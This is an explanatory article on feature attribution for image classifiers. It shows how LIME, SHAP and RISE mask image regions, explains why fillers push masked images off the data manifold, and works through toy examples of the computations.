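# Off-manifold perturbation in subset-based feature attribution for images

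## What does it mean to explain an image classifier by hiding parts of the picture?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, without giving reasons for the scores. One large family of explanation methods looks for those reasons by hiding part of the picture, running the classifier again and recording how much the score changes. LIME, SHAP and RISE, three widely used methods of this kind, hide many different combinations of regions and use the results to map which regions mattered. But a picture with regions blotted out is unlike almost anything in the classifier's training data, so the change in score may reflect the blots as much as the loss of what they cover.

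In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) gave a photograph of a freight car to a ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The network gave the class "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a small grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out the background instead, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003.

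Taken at face value, the background is worth 0.829 and the hidden piece of the car 0.441. The network may rely on the scenery, or a freight car surrounded by flat grey may be so unlike a photograph that the network's output on it means very little. The three probabilities fit either explanation. They also don't compare the car and background fairly, because the hidden piece of the car was a square of 29 by 29 pixels, under 2% of the picture, and the greyed-out background was far larger.

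### Scores and attributions

A network like this one takes a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. Its last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so the network cannot output "none of these", and even an entirely grey picture gets a full set of class probabilities. For the same reason, the probability of "freight car" can drop because another class's logit has risen, even if the freight car's own logit is unchanged. An explanation can track either the probability or the logit. Agarwal and Nguyen use the probability, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,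 define their explanations on the logit.

An attribution is a score for each image region that measures how much it contributed to a given prediction. The scores form an attribution map when displayed over the picture as a heat map. In Agarwal and Nguyen's version, every pixel gets a value between −1 and 1, which is negative if the pixel counted against the class. The simplest way to make such a map is to slide a grey square across the picture and, at each position, subtract the new probability from the original one. Agarwal and Nguyen move the square three pixels at a time, which gives 66 positions across and 66 down, so one map takes 4,356 runs of the classifier. They then enlarge this small map to full size.

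Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. They found the same principle in 26 explanation methods, which differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results as a score or a selection of features. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, illustrate the principle with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. The change in the prediction when the owner is removed shows how much the classifier relied on there being a person in the picture.

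However, Mill's method requires that the two cases differ only in the factor being tested. Covering the owner with a grey shape removes the owner but also adds the shape to the picture.

### Why every removal is a replacement

A convolutional network, the type used on the freight car, works by sliding small filters over the grid of pixels. A three-by-three filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine learned weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. All nine cells have to hold a number, and no number means "nothing here". As Jain and colleagues put it, one cannot leave a "hole" in the image for the network to ignore. (Vision transformers, a newer design that handles the picture as a set of patches, can do without some of the patches.)

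Removing an object from a real scene would reveal what was behind it, but a photograph doesn't record that, so something else, called the filler, has to go in the gap. Black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region are all common fillers, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for any of them. The usual argument for black is that values near zero should be neutral, but this holds at best for a simple model. If a network adds constants at each layer, or if only part of the picture is blank, black is as arbitrary as any other colour. Agarwal and Nguyen's network also subtracts the average ImageNet colour from each pixel first, so a zero at its input represents mid-grey rather than black.

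The vocabulary is easiest to fix on a small example. Take a picture of a dog on a lawn, and let a segmentation program divide it into six patches of adjacent, similar pixels: sky, hedge, the dog's head, the dog's body, sunlit grass and shaded grass. Each patch is a superpixel, which the method hides or shows as one unit. Suppose that in one query only the head and the sunlit grass stay in view. Those two make up the visible set, S, which the literature on Shapley values (the game theory behind SHAP) calls a coalition. The mask is the same choice written as zeros and ones, here (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. With grey as the filler, the classifier receives a grey rectangle containing a dog's head and a strip of bright lawn. In symbols, for a picture x, a mask m and a filler r, the input is

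x̄ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and each pixel takes the mask value of its superpixel. (Agarwal and Nguyen write their masks the other way round, with 1 for hidden.)

An image divided into six superpixels has 64 possible masks. With 50 superpixels, the default in the LIME software that Agarwal and Nguyen used, each superpixel covers roughly a thousand pixels and there are about 10^15 possible masks. That is too many to run, so the methods use a sample of masks.

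If hiding a region is meant to represent not knowing what it contains, the output should at least not depend on its contents. Covert and colleagues formally require that two pictures that match in the visible regions get the same output, whatever their hidden parts contain. Filling the hidden region with a fixed grey meets this requirement, but blurring it does not, because the blurred values are computed from the pixels that were supposed to be removed.

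Passing does not guarantee that the information has gone, however. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, traced the outline of each bird and filled it in. The classifier Inception-v3 was right on 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% of the versions with blurred birds and 13.3% of those with flat grey birds. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the birds' outlines, which were still visible, and some from the unaltered surroundings. The experiment does not separate the two.

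### The data manifold

The filler that replaces a hidden part of the picture can leave too much information about that part. It can also produce an image that no camera would record. To explain precisely what goes wrong in that second case, we need to describe where photographs lie among all possible arrays of pixels.

Very few of the possible arrays of pixels look like photographs. A grid filled with random values looks like static, and *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications* (2023) notes that "not every pattern of pixels is an image". In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimate that, of about 10^9,860 possible grey pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, some 10^5,180 resemble ImageNet photographs, or about one in 10^4,680. The data manifold is the small part of the space where images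 like the training data lie. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, so the data manifold can be pictured as a thin, curved sheet hanging in a very large room.

Why a sheet? Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, give an account in terms of hidden causes. Suppose that d underlying causes z_1, …, z_d (the object, its pose, the light and so on) generate all n pixel values, up to a little noise ε:

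x_i = g_i(z_1, …, z_d; ε_i) for i = 1, …, n

If the noise is small, a picture can change in only d independent ways and still be a possible picture, each way being a change in one of the causes. The n pixel values therefore satisfy n − d constraints of the form Ψ_k(x_1, …, x_n) = 0.

The smallest case, an example from Sarpong and Commey, has two features that are always equal. With n = 2, d = 1 and the single constraint x_2 − x_1 = 0, all the data lie on a diagonal line. If we keep x_1 = 1 visible and fill x_2 with 0, we get the point (1, 0), which is off the line even though 1 is an ordinary value for the first feature and 0 may be an ordinary value for the second.

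Images work the same way on a larger scale. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a set of 698 grey pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Their variation is usually attributed to three causes, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting, which leaves 4,096 − 3 = 4,093 constraints on the pixels. If the left half of a picture lit from one side is joined to the right half of a picture lit from the other, both halves are genuine, but no setting of camera and lamp produces them together. Frye and colleagues call such a composite a splice, and it will generally break the constraints. Replacing half of the face with flat grey breaks them more obviously, because no position of the lamp makes two thousand pixels of a face exactly equal.

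Nobody knows d with any confidence for real photographs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images and got between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 pixel values. These figures are probably much too low, because *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife, 2025) reports that later work found that the method severely underestimates dimension. For handwritten digits, Pope and colleagues got 7 to 13, while a newer technique gives 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. Even for the face pictures, which supposedly have three causes, estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7 depending on the estimator.

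Guth and colleagues go further and question whether images lie on a single sheet at all. In their model, the number of directions in which a picture can vary depends on the picture. It is low for a small object on a blank background and close to the full number of pixels for dense texture. The count of n − d constraints is therefore best treated as an idealisation. The argument about fillers depends only on a weaker claim that is much harder to doubt, namely that the visible part of a photograph narrows down what the hidden part can be, and that a filler chosen without regard to the visible part will usually fall outside that range.

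Their model also gives a uniform mid-grey picture a higher probability density than any of the example photographs they compared it with, so "off the manifold" should not be read as "improbable" in the everyday sense. Simple pictures get high densities, but blank ones are still rare in a collection of photographs because so few different blank pictures are possible. A photograph with half its superpixels greyed out could therefore have a fairly high density and yet resemble nothing the classifier was trained on.

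### Outside the training distribution

Machine-learning researchers call an input out of distribution when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same distinction and counts changes of style and deliberately doctored images as covariate shift. A half-hidden photograph of a freight car is also covariate shift, because the input looks different but the class is the same. An off-manifold input, a pixel array far from the data manifold, is an extreme case.

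Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the training pictures, but it doesn't directly constrain the output on other inputs, including off-manifold ones. In the two-feature example, suppose one model returns x_1 and another returns x_2. They agree on every possible data point, so no amount of training data can distinguish them, but at (1, 0) the first returns 1 and the second returns 0. Frye and colleagues make the general point that adding any of the n − d constraints to any of a model's n inputs leaves its behaviour on the data unchanged, because each constraint equals zero there. For the face pictures, this gives nearly 17 million independent ways to alter a model without changing its output on any real picture. The network's design and the course of its training determine which version results.

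A network's output on an off-manifold input is not necessarily wrong. Networks often extend sensibly to pictures somewhat unlike their training data, but they can also fail badly and with great confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that no person could recognise but that the networks of the day assigned to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence, including white static labelled as a lion. They searched for these images deliberately, so the result proves that such images exist but does not show that covering part of a picture with an ordinary grey patch produces one.

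However, ordinary patches can also change a classifier's output regardless of what they hide. Jain and colleagues blacked out randomly chosen squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified the result as a crossword puzzle, a label that plausibly describes the black squares but has nothing to do with the flatworm. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a network correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out patches that had no bearing on the diagnosis changed the output to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution that used this second output without correction would credit those patches with the diagnosis.

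## How do LIME, SHAP and RISE choose subsets and fill the gaps?

If blacking out a few irrelevant patches can change a model's output from "tumor" to "healthy", then the number of patches a method hides at once and what it replaces them with both matter. LIME, SHAP and RISE all run the model on hundreds or thousands of masked images and combine the outputs into one score per region. They differ in how they choose the masks, what they fill the hidden regions with, and how they calculate the scores.

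A small invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Reduce the picture of the dog on the lawn to three superpixels, the head, the body and the grass, and suppose that the classifier gives "dog" these probabilities:

| Visible | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 |
| head | 0.30 |
| body | 0.20 |
| grass | 0.10 |
| head and body | 0.50 |
| head and grass | 0.40 |
| body and grass | 0.20 |
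| everything | 0.90 |

Adding the grass to the head and body raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90. As with the freight car, we cannot tell from the outputs alone whether the classifier uses the grass as evidence or does badly on any image with a region removed.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the classifier around one picture with a linear model whose inputs are the zeros and ones of the mask. The public software differs from the paper in several ways, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes what the software does.

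LIME first divides the picture into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions (three for colour, two for position) and groups the points around the densest regions. The number of superpixels therefore varies from picture to picture. Garreau and Mardaoui show an example with 72 and take about 100 as typical. Agarwal and Nguyen used 50, which is also the number used in the arithmetic below. However small the superpixels are, the resulting explanation can't capture a property of the whole picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no pattern of present and absent superpixels would explain.

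Next, the software draws 1,000 masks by tossing a fair coin for each superpixel. A hidden superpixel J gets its own mean colour, so in each colour channel all its pixels take the value

r_J = (1/|J|) Σ_{u ∈ J} x_u

where |J| is the number of pixels in J. The classifier's output y_i for mask i then gets a weight π_i, which is larger when more of the picture is visible. For a mask that hides a fraction t of the superpixels,

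π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν² ), with ν = 0.25

The term 1 − √(1 − t) is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. The weight is 1 for the intact picture, 0.98 when a tenth of the superpixels are hidden, 0.50 when half are hidden, and 0.02 when nine tenths are hidden.

The last step is a weighted ridge regression. The software finds the intercept β_0 and the coefficients β_1, …, β_d that minimise

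Σ_i π_i (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

where z_ij is 1 if mask i shows superpixel j and 0 if it hides it. The λ term discourages large coefficients, but at its default of 1 it has little effect with 1,000 masks. The coefficient β_j is the attribution of superpixel j, and users typically look at the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

In the dog example, with each of the eight masks equally frequent and λ set to zero, the coefficients are 0.52 for the head, 0.34 for the body and 0.24 for the grass, with an intercept of −0.29. The linear model predicts −0.29 + 0.52 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 0.81 for the intact picture, while the classifier's output was 0.90. Without the weights, the coefficients would be 0.375, 0.225 and 0.125. The weighting raises all three because it emphasises the nearly complete pictures, and here removing a piece lowers the classifier's output most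 when the other two are visible.

The 2016 LIME paper greys out the hidden superpixels. It draws the number of visible superpixels uniformly at random, then chooses which ones to show, and it measures the distance between pictures pixel by pixel. Instead of ridge regression, it uses a two-stage fit that first selects a few superpixels (ten in its photographic example) and then estimates their coefficients by least squares.

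According to the LIME documentation, the fill colour is unset by default, and *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) confirms that the software then fills each hidden superpixel with its mean colour. Like a blur, the mean comes from the hidden pixels, so hidden sunlit grass is still a patch of bright green. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that filling a nearly uniform superpixel with its mean hardly changes the picture, so the superpixel's coefficient can be close to zero even if the classifier depends on it. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fillers on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the mean colour of the whole picture and the median colour along its border, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

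### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is one of the most widely used methods for explaining a trained model, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). It uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing money that several players have earned together. Each player's share is the increase in earnings when that player joins the group, averaged over all possible orders of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to predictions. For an image, the players are the regions and the earnings are v(S), the model's output when only the regions in S are visible.

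The dog example has six orders:

| Order of appearance | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| head, grass, body | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| body, head, grass | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| body, grass, head | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| grass, head, body | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| grass, body, head | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.25** | **0.15** |

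In the first row, adding the head raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, adding the body raises it to 0.50, and adding the grass raises it to 0.90. The grass adds 0.40 if it comes last and nothing if it comes first. Its average of 0.15 comes mostly from the two orders in which it is added last and completes the image.

For d regions, with N the set of all of them, the general formula is

φ_j = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

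The first bracket is the fraction of the d! orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region j.

Lundberg and Lee's case for the formula is a uniqueness theorem. They consider explanations that assign one number to each region and add the numbers up, and they impose three conditions:

- Local accuracy: the scores, added to the output for the fully hidden picture, give the actual prediction. Here 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90.
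- Missingness: a feature absent from the input under explanation scores zero. This has no effect on a photograph, where every region is present.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before to every visible set, its score does not fall.

Only the Shapley values meet all three. Game theorists more often derive the same formula from efficiency (another name for local accuracy), symmetry (two players who always contribute equally get equal shares), the dummy axiom (a player who never contributes gets nothing) and additivity (the shares from two games add up when the games are combined). Both derivations assume that v is already fixed. Changing the filler from black to blur changes v, so a different set of scores becomes the only one that satisfies the axioms, and the axioms provide no basis for choosing between the two sets.

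Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features. That expectation is hard to compute, so in practice they either average the output over hidden values drawn independently of the visible ones or set the hidden features to their means. The original SHAP therefore takes its fillers from the data and has no standard colour for hidden parts of an image.

Fifty superpixels have about 3 × 10^64 possible orders, so the software has to sample them. Permutation sampling picks a random order, starts with every region hidden and reveals them one at a time. Each order takes 51 runs of the classifier and gives one contribution for every region, so twenty orders take 1,020 runs, about as many as one LIME explanation uses.

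KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, gets to the same values by regression. It fits a linear model to the masks as LIME does, but without a ridge penalty, and it weights a mask with s visible regions by

π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with s visible regions. The weight is infinite for the fully hidden and the fully visible picture, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly at both ends.

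With three regions, the six masks between the empty picture and the full one each get a weight of 1/3, and the regression can be done by hand. Showing only the head adds 0.20 to the output of the empty picture, and hiding only the head takes 0.70 from the output of the full one, so the average for the head is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the body and 0.20 for the grass. These scores add up to 0.95, but the output rises by only 0.80 from the empty picture to the full one. Least squares subtracts the excess of 0.15 equally from the three scores, which gives the Shapley values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's own weights as heuristic, and those weights produce the gap between 0.81 and 0.90 in the dog example.

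The current SHAP library has no default filler for images. Users must supply an array of pixel values, the dimensions of a blur, or the name of one of two classical inpainting algorithms, "inpaint_telea" or "inpaint_ns". Both algorithms spread colours and edges inwards from the border of the hole. Unlike a blur, they compute the filler from the visible pixels, so the hidden content does not leak through. According to a glossary by the software company Ultralytics, they work well on scratches and dust but produce a smear when the hole is large. Most holes in a SHAP query are much larger than a scratch.

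SHAP's own example for photographs fills the gaps with the Telea algorithm and runs the classifier 500 times. For images, SHAP defaults to its Partition explainer rather than KernelSHAP. This explainer splits the picture into smaller and smaller rectangles and divides the credit at each split, which gives Owen values, a relative of Shapley values for players in groups. "SHAP values" reported for an image may therefore be based on superpixels or rectangles, with any of several fillers.

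### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without superpixels, which they suspect of missing the regions that matter. (RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation.) Hiding each pixel independently would be the obvious alternative, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 such masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can swing a network's output for reasons unrelated to the object. They settled on coarse, soft-edged masks instead:

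1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability p = 0.5, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells smoothly into each other.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

RISE multiplies the picture by the mask. Pixels where the mask is 0 go to zero, pixels where it is 1 stay as they are, and the many pixels in between are dimmer than in the original. The score of pixel u is an average of the masks, weighted by the classifier's outputs:

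a(u) = (1 / pN) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u)

where N is the number of masks, M_i is mask i and f gives the probability of the class. For masks made only of zeros and ones, as Covert and colleagues note, this is the average output over all the masks that show the pixel.

If the three regions of the dog image were grid cells, RISE would give them scores of 0.525, 0.45 and 0.40. A region with no influence would still score 0.3375, the mean of all eight outputs, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative, and the grass has less influence than its score suggests.

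RISE is also closer to LIME than the two descriptions suggest. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if all masks have equal weight, LIME's coefficient tends to

β_j = 2 ( E[f | j visible] − E[f] )

The first expectation is the RISE score for zero-or-one masks. Subtracting the mean of 0.3375 from the three scores above and doubling the results gives 0.375, 0.225 and 0.125, the unweighted LIME coefficients. RISE and unweighted LIME would always rank the regions identically if they used the same regions, coin-flip masks and filler. When RISE and LIME rank the parts of a photograph differently, the cause must be the shape of the regions, the filler, LIME's weights or chance.

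A filler can add evidence of its own. In discussing how to test attributions, Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background may lead the classifier to predict "balloon". The soft edges of RISE's masks reduce that risk, but the masks still leave dark areas in the image.

Public implementations keep the zero filler but differ in other settings. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* uses 8,000 masks, as the original experiments did for ResNet-50, and Xplique uses 4,000, as they did for the older VGG16. DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* uses 1,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid and by default tunes the visible fraction automatically, so the share of the picture hidden can vary between explanations. Facebook's code multiplies the user's input array by the mask, so the hidden areas are mid-grey rather than black if the user has already subtracted the average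 colour.

### How much of the picture each method hides

LIME flips a fair coin to decide whether to hide each superpixel, so with 50 superpixels it hides 25 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50/4) ≈ 3.5. About 97% of its masks hide between 18 and 32. LIME gives more weight to images with fewer hidden superpixels, but the weight only falls from 0.73 with 18 hidden to 0.28 with 32 hidden, and the weighted average is still about 24 hidden superpixels.

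Permutation sampling instead spreads its queries evenly across sizes of visible set. There are C(d − 1, s) sets of s regions that could precede region j, and the Shapley formula gives each a weight of s!(d − s − 1)!/d!. The product is 1/d for every s, so each size is equally likely. One pass through an order of 50 regions visits each size from 0 to 50 once.

KernelSHAP leans towards the extremes. The total weight of all masks with s visible regions is (d − 1)/(s(d − s)), which for d = 50 is 1 at s = 1 and s = 49 but only 0.08 at s = 25. Assuming that the software draws masks in proportion to their weight, the methods compare as follows:

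| Method (50 regions) | Mean number hidden | Standard deviation | Queries hiding 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, public software | 25 | 3.5 | 2 in a billion |
| LIME, 2016 paper | 25 | 14.7 | about 12% |
| SHAP, permutation sampling | 25 | 14.7 | about 12% |
| SHAP, KernelSHAP | 25 | 18.7 | about 27% |
| RISE (49 cells) | 24.5 | 3.5 | 4 in a billion |

The row for the 2016 version of LIME is based on the assumption that all visible-set sizes from 0 to 50 are equally likely. The KernelSHAP row excludes the image with everything hidden and the image with nothing hidden. The RISE numbers refer to the coarse grid before enlargement turns its edges into gradients.

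Although the L in LIME stands for "local", the linear model is fitted to the original photograph and to pictures that almost always have at least a quarter of their superpixels replaced. Its coefficients therefore describe how the classifier behaves when about half of the picture is replaced. SHAP does include nearly intact pictures, but it includes an equal number that are nearly blank. In KernelSHAP, another 27% of the weight falls on pictures with five or fewer regions visible. The table alone does not show that one method is safer, because whether a classifier handles half-empty or nearly blank pictures worse depends on the classifier and the filler.

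### Sampling noise

The dog example used every possible mask, so its scores contain no sampling error. With 50 superpixels, there are too many masks to try them all, so two runs of the same method on the same photograph use different samples of masks and return somewhat different maps. Using more masks reduces this sampling error but not the error caused by the filler, so even two runs that return identical maps may both show the same artefact.

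Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, measured the noise in a version of RISE that they had adapted to Aurora, a neural network that forecasts the weather. They ran it with two independent sets of masks and compared the resulting maps. With 32 masks per set, the maps had a mean correlation of about 0.06, almost no agreement. With 1,024 masks per set, the correlation was 0.68. A check within a single run gave higher correlations, rising from 0.30 to 1.00, presumably because it compared earlier versions of a map with its final version.

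The two correlations between independent runs fit a simple model in which each map is a fixed pattern plus random noise whose variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of masks. Two runs with N masks each should then correlate at N/(N + c) for some constant c. Setting c to 480 gives 0.06 for 32 masks and 0.68 for 1,024. By the same formula, reaching 0.95 would take about 9,000 masks.

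These figures should not be applied to photographs. The test was small, with two sets of masks and a handful of forecasts, and Koprolin and colleagues treat it as a check of their software. They also filled the hidden areas with a smoothed version of the weather data and used a grid of 18 by 36 cells. They therefore had 648 cells to score from at most 1,024 masks, whereas the original RISE has 49 cells and at least 4,000 masks. Even so, Petsiuk and colleagues found some of their maps noisy, especially for pictures with objects of different sizes, and attributed part of the background speckle to the limited number of masks.

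Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of masks grows, but their theorem requires a number of masks proportional to d^7 · e^(4/ν²). At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10^27, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a run with 1,000 masks. However, when they tested LIME on an artificial detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a certain shape are bright and 0 otherwise, the coefficients from five runs of 1,000 masks were close to the theoretical ones.

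Coin flips do fall short when the same detector's shape extends over many superpixels. If it covers p superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). For four superpixels that is 1/8, compared with a Shapley value of 1/4. For ten it is about 1/500. All ten are visible in only one mask out of 1,024 on average, so in a standard run of 1,000 masks the detector may fire on only one, or on none besides the original picture.

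## What do these methods assume about how image regions depend on one another?

LIME randomly decides whether to hide each superpixel, independently of the others, so hiding a dog's head doesn't change the chance that the dog's body is hidden too. Researchers also often describe SHAP as assuming independent features, but that assumption concerns what the regions contain. It is false for photographs, because a dog's head usually has a dog's body next to it. A programmer is still free to hide regions independently, even when their contents are related.

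### Masks and contents

LIME randomly decides whether to hide each superpixel, independently of the others. This independence is harmless in itself, and it helps LIME's regression separate the superpixels' effects because hiding one doesn't make hiding another more likely.

SHAP's masks do not hide regions independently of one another. Permutation sampling makes every size of visible set equally likely, so if one region is visible, the visible set is probably large and any other region is probably visible too. Two given regions are both visible with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if a fair coin flip decided each region. SHAP nevertheless has a reputation for assuming independence because of how it fills hidden regions. When the head is visible and the body is hidden, the original SHAP replaces the body with content chosen independently of the head.

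Whether a method assumes that regions are independent depends on how it computes its value function, v(S). A method could choose which regions to hide by independent coin tosses and still avoid the assumption by using filler that fits the visible regions. Hiding one region at a time, with no randomness, would involve the assumption if the filler were chosen without regard to the visible regions.

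### Three value functions

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) distinguish three main value functions in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. Let x_S be the contents of the visible regions, S̄ the set of hidden regions and X a random picture from the data.

- Baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄), where r is a fixed filler.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ], where X_S̄ follows its overall distribution p(X_S̄), whatever the visible regions contain.
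- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) | X_S = x_S ], where X_S̄ follows its distribution among pictures that match the visible regions.

Suppose only the dog's head and the sunlit grass are visible. The baseline version runs the classifier once, on the head and grass surrounded by grey. The marginal version fills the four hidden regions with pixels from a random photograph in the data, runs the classifier, and averages the results over many such photographs. If one of them shows a harbour, the dog's head appears among masts. The conditional version averages only over content that occurs alongside this head and this grass, which nearly always includes a dog's body.

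The marginal version is thus an average of baseline versions, with each donor as one baseline. Chen and colleagues note that its Shapley values are likewise averages of the baseline Shapley values. Averaging also reduces LIME's problem with nearly uniform superpixels, because a region that matches one donor will differ from others.

Methods also differ in whether all the hidden regions come from the same donor. Marginal sampling uses one donor for all of them, while some methods draw each hidden region separately, from the product of the marginals. If 25 of 50 superpixels are hidden, the marginal version produces a collage of two photographs, and the product version a collage of up to 26. Chen and colleagues call the marginal assumption milder because it requires only that the hidden regions as a group are independent of the visible ones. This is true for a single query, but SHAP considers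 every possible visible set S, and if the hidden regions are independent of the visible ones for every S, then all the regions are independent of one another.

The methods from the previous section fit these definitions as follows:

| Method | Filler | Value function | Does the filler depend on the visible regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 2016 paper | grey | baseline | no |
| LIME, public software | the superpixel's mean colour | baseline, with a filler that varies by picture | no, only on the hidden ones |
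| RISE | zero | baseline | no |
| KernelSHAP, 2017 paper | values from other data points | marginal | no |
| SHAP's photograph example | Telea inpainting | none of the three exactly | yes, on pixels near the gap |

Telea inpainting comes closest to the conditional version, but it fills the region with one smooth guess instead of averaging over all plausible contents.

### When the marginal and conditional versions agree

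If the hidden regions are independent of the visible ones, knowing the visible ones does not change the distribution of the hidden ones:

p(X_S̄ | X_S = x_S) = p(X_S̄)

The two expectations are then equal because they average the same function over the same distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that, when features are independent, Shapley values from conditional expectations equal those from randomly drawn baselines.

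Lundberg and Lee relied on this equality. They defined SHAP by the conditional expectation and then simplified it in two steps:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
≈ E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]  (assuming independent features)
≈ f(x_S, E[X_S̄])  (assuming also a linear model)

Lundberg and Lee present both assumptions as optional ways to simplify the computation. Photographs require some simplification because hardly any other picture in a dataset contains exactly the same dog's head in the same place, so there is almost nothing to average over. KernelSHAP assumes independence. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), this gives biased estimates of the conditional value function when the features are dependent. The marginal version is still widely used, which *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, attributes to simpler computation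 and easily available software.

The linear step replaces the average of the outputs with the output for an average input. These are equal for a linear model, but an image classifier is far from linear. Lundberg and Lee also regard LIME's way of hiding features as equivalent to the last line of the formula. For photographs the match is loose at best, because the formula averages over many pictures, while the public LIME software averages the pixels of one superpixel in one picture.

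### Two pixels that are always equal

A two-pixel example shows how much the independence step can change an attribution. Each pixel is either 0 or 1, and the two are always equal. Half of all pictures are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The model outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It also outputs c for (1, 0) and d for (0, 1), although these two pictures never occur. We want to explain its output of 1 for (1, 1).

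| Visible | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| pixel 1 | (1 + c)/2 | 1 |
| pixel 2 | (1 + d)/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When nothing is visible, both versions average the output over real pictures, which gives 1/2. When only pixel 1 is visible, the marginal version fills pixel 2 with 0 or 1 equally often, so it averages the outputs 1 and c. The conditional version always fills pixel 2 with 1, because no other value occurs next to a 1.

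With two pixels there are only two orders of appearance. Pixel 1 comes first in one and second in the other, so its Shapley value is

φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

The marginal version gives ½ · c/2 + ½ · (1 − d)/2, and the same calculation for pixel 2 swaps c and d:

φ_1 = 1/4 + (c − d)/4
φ_2 = 1/4 − (c − d)/4

The conditional version gives ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = 1/4 for each pixel, whatever c and d are.

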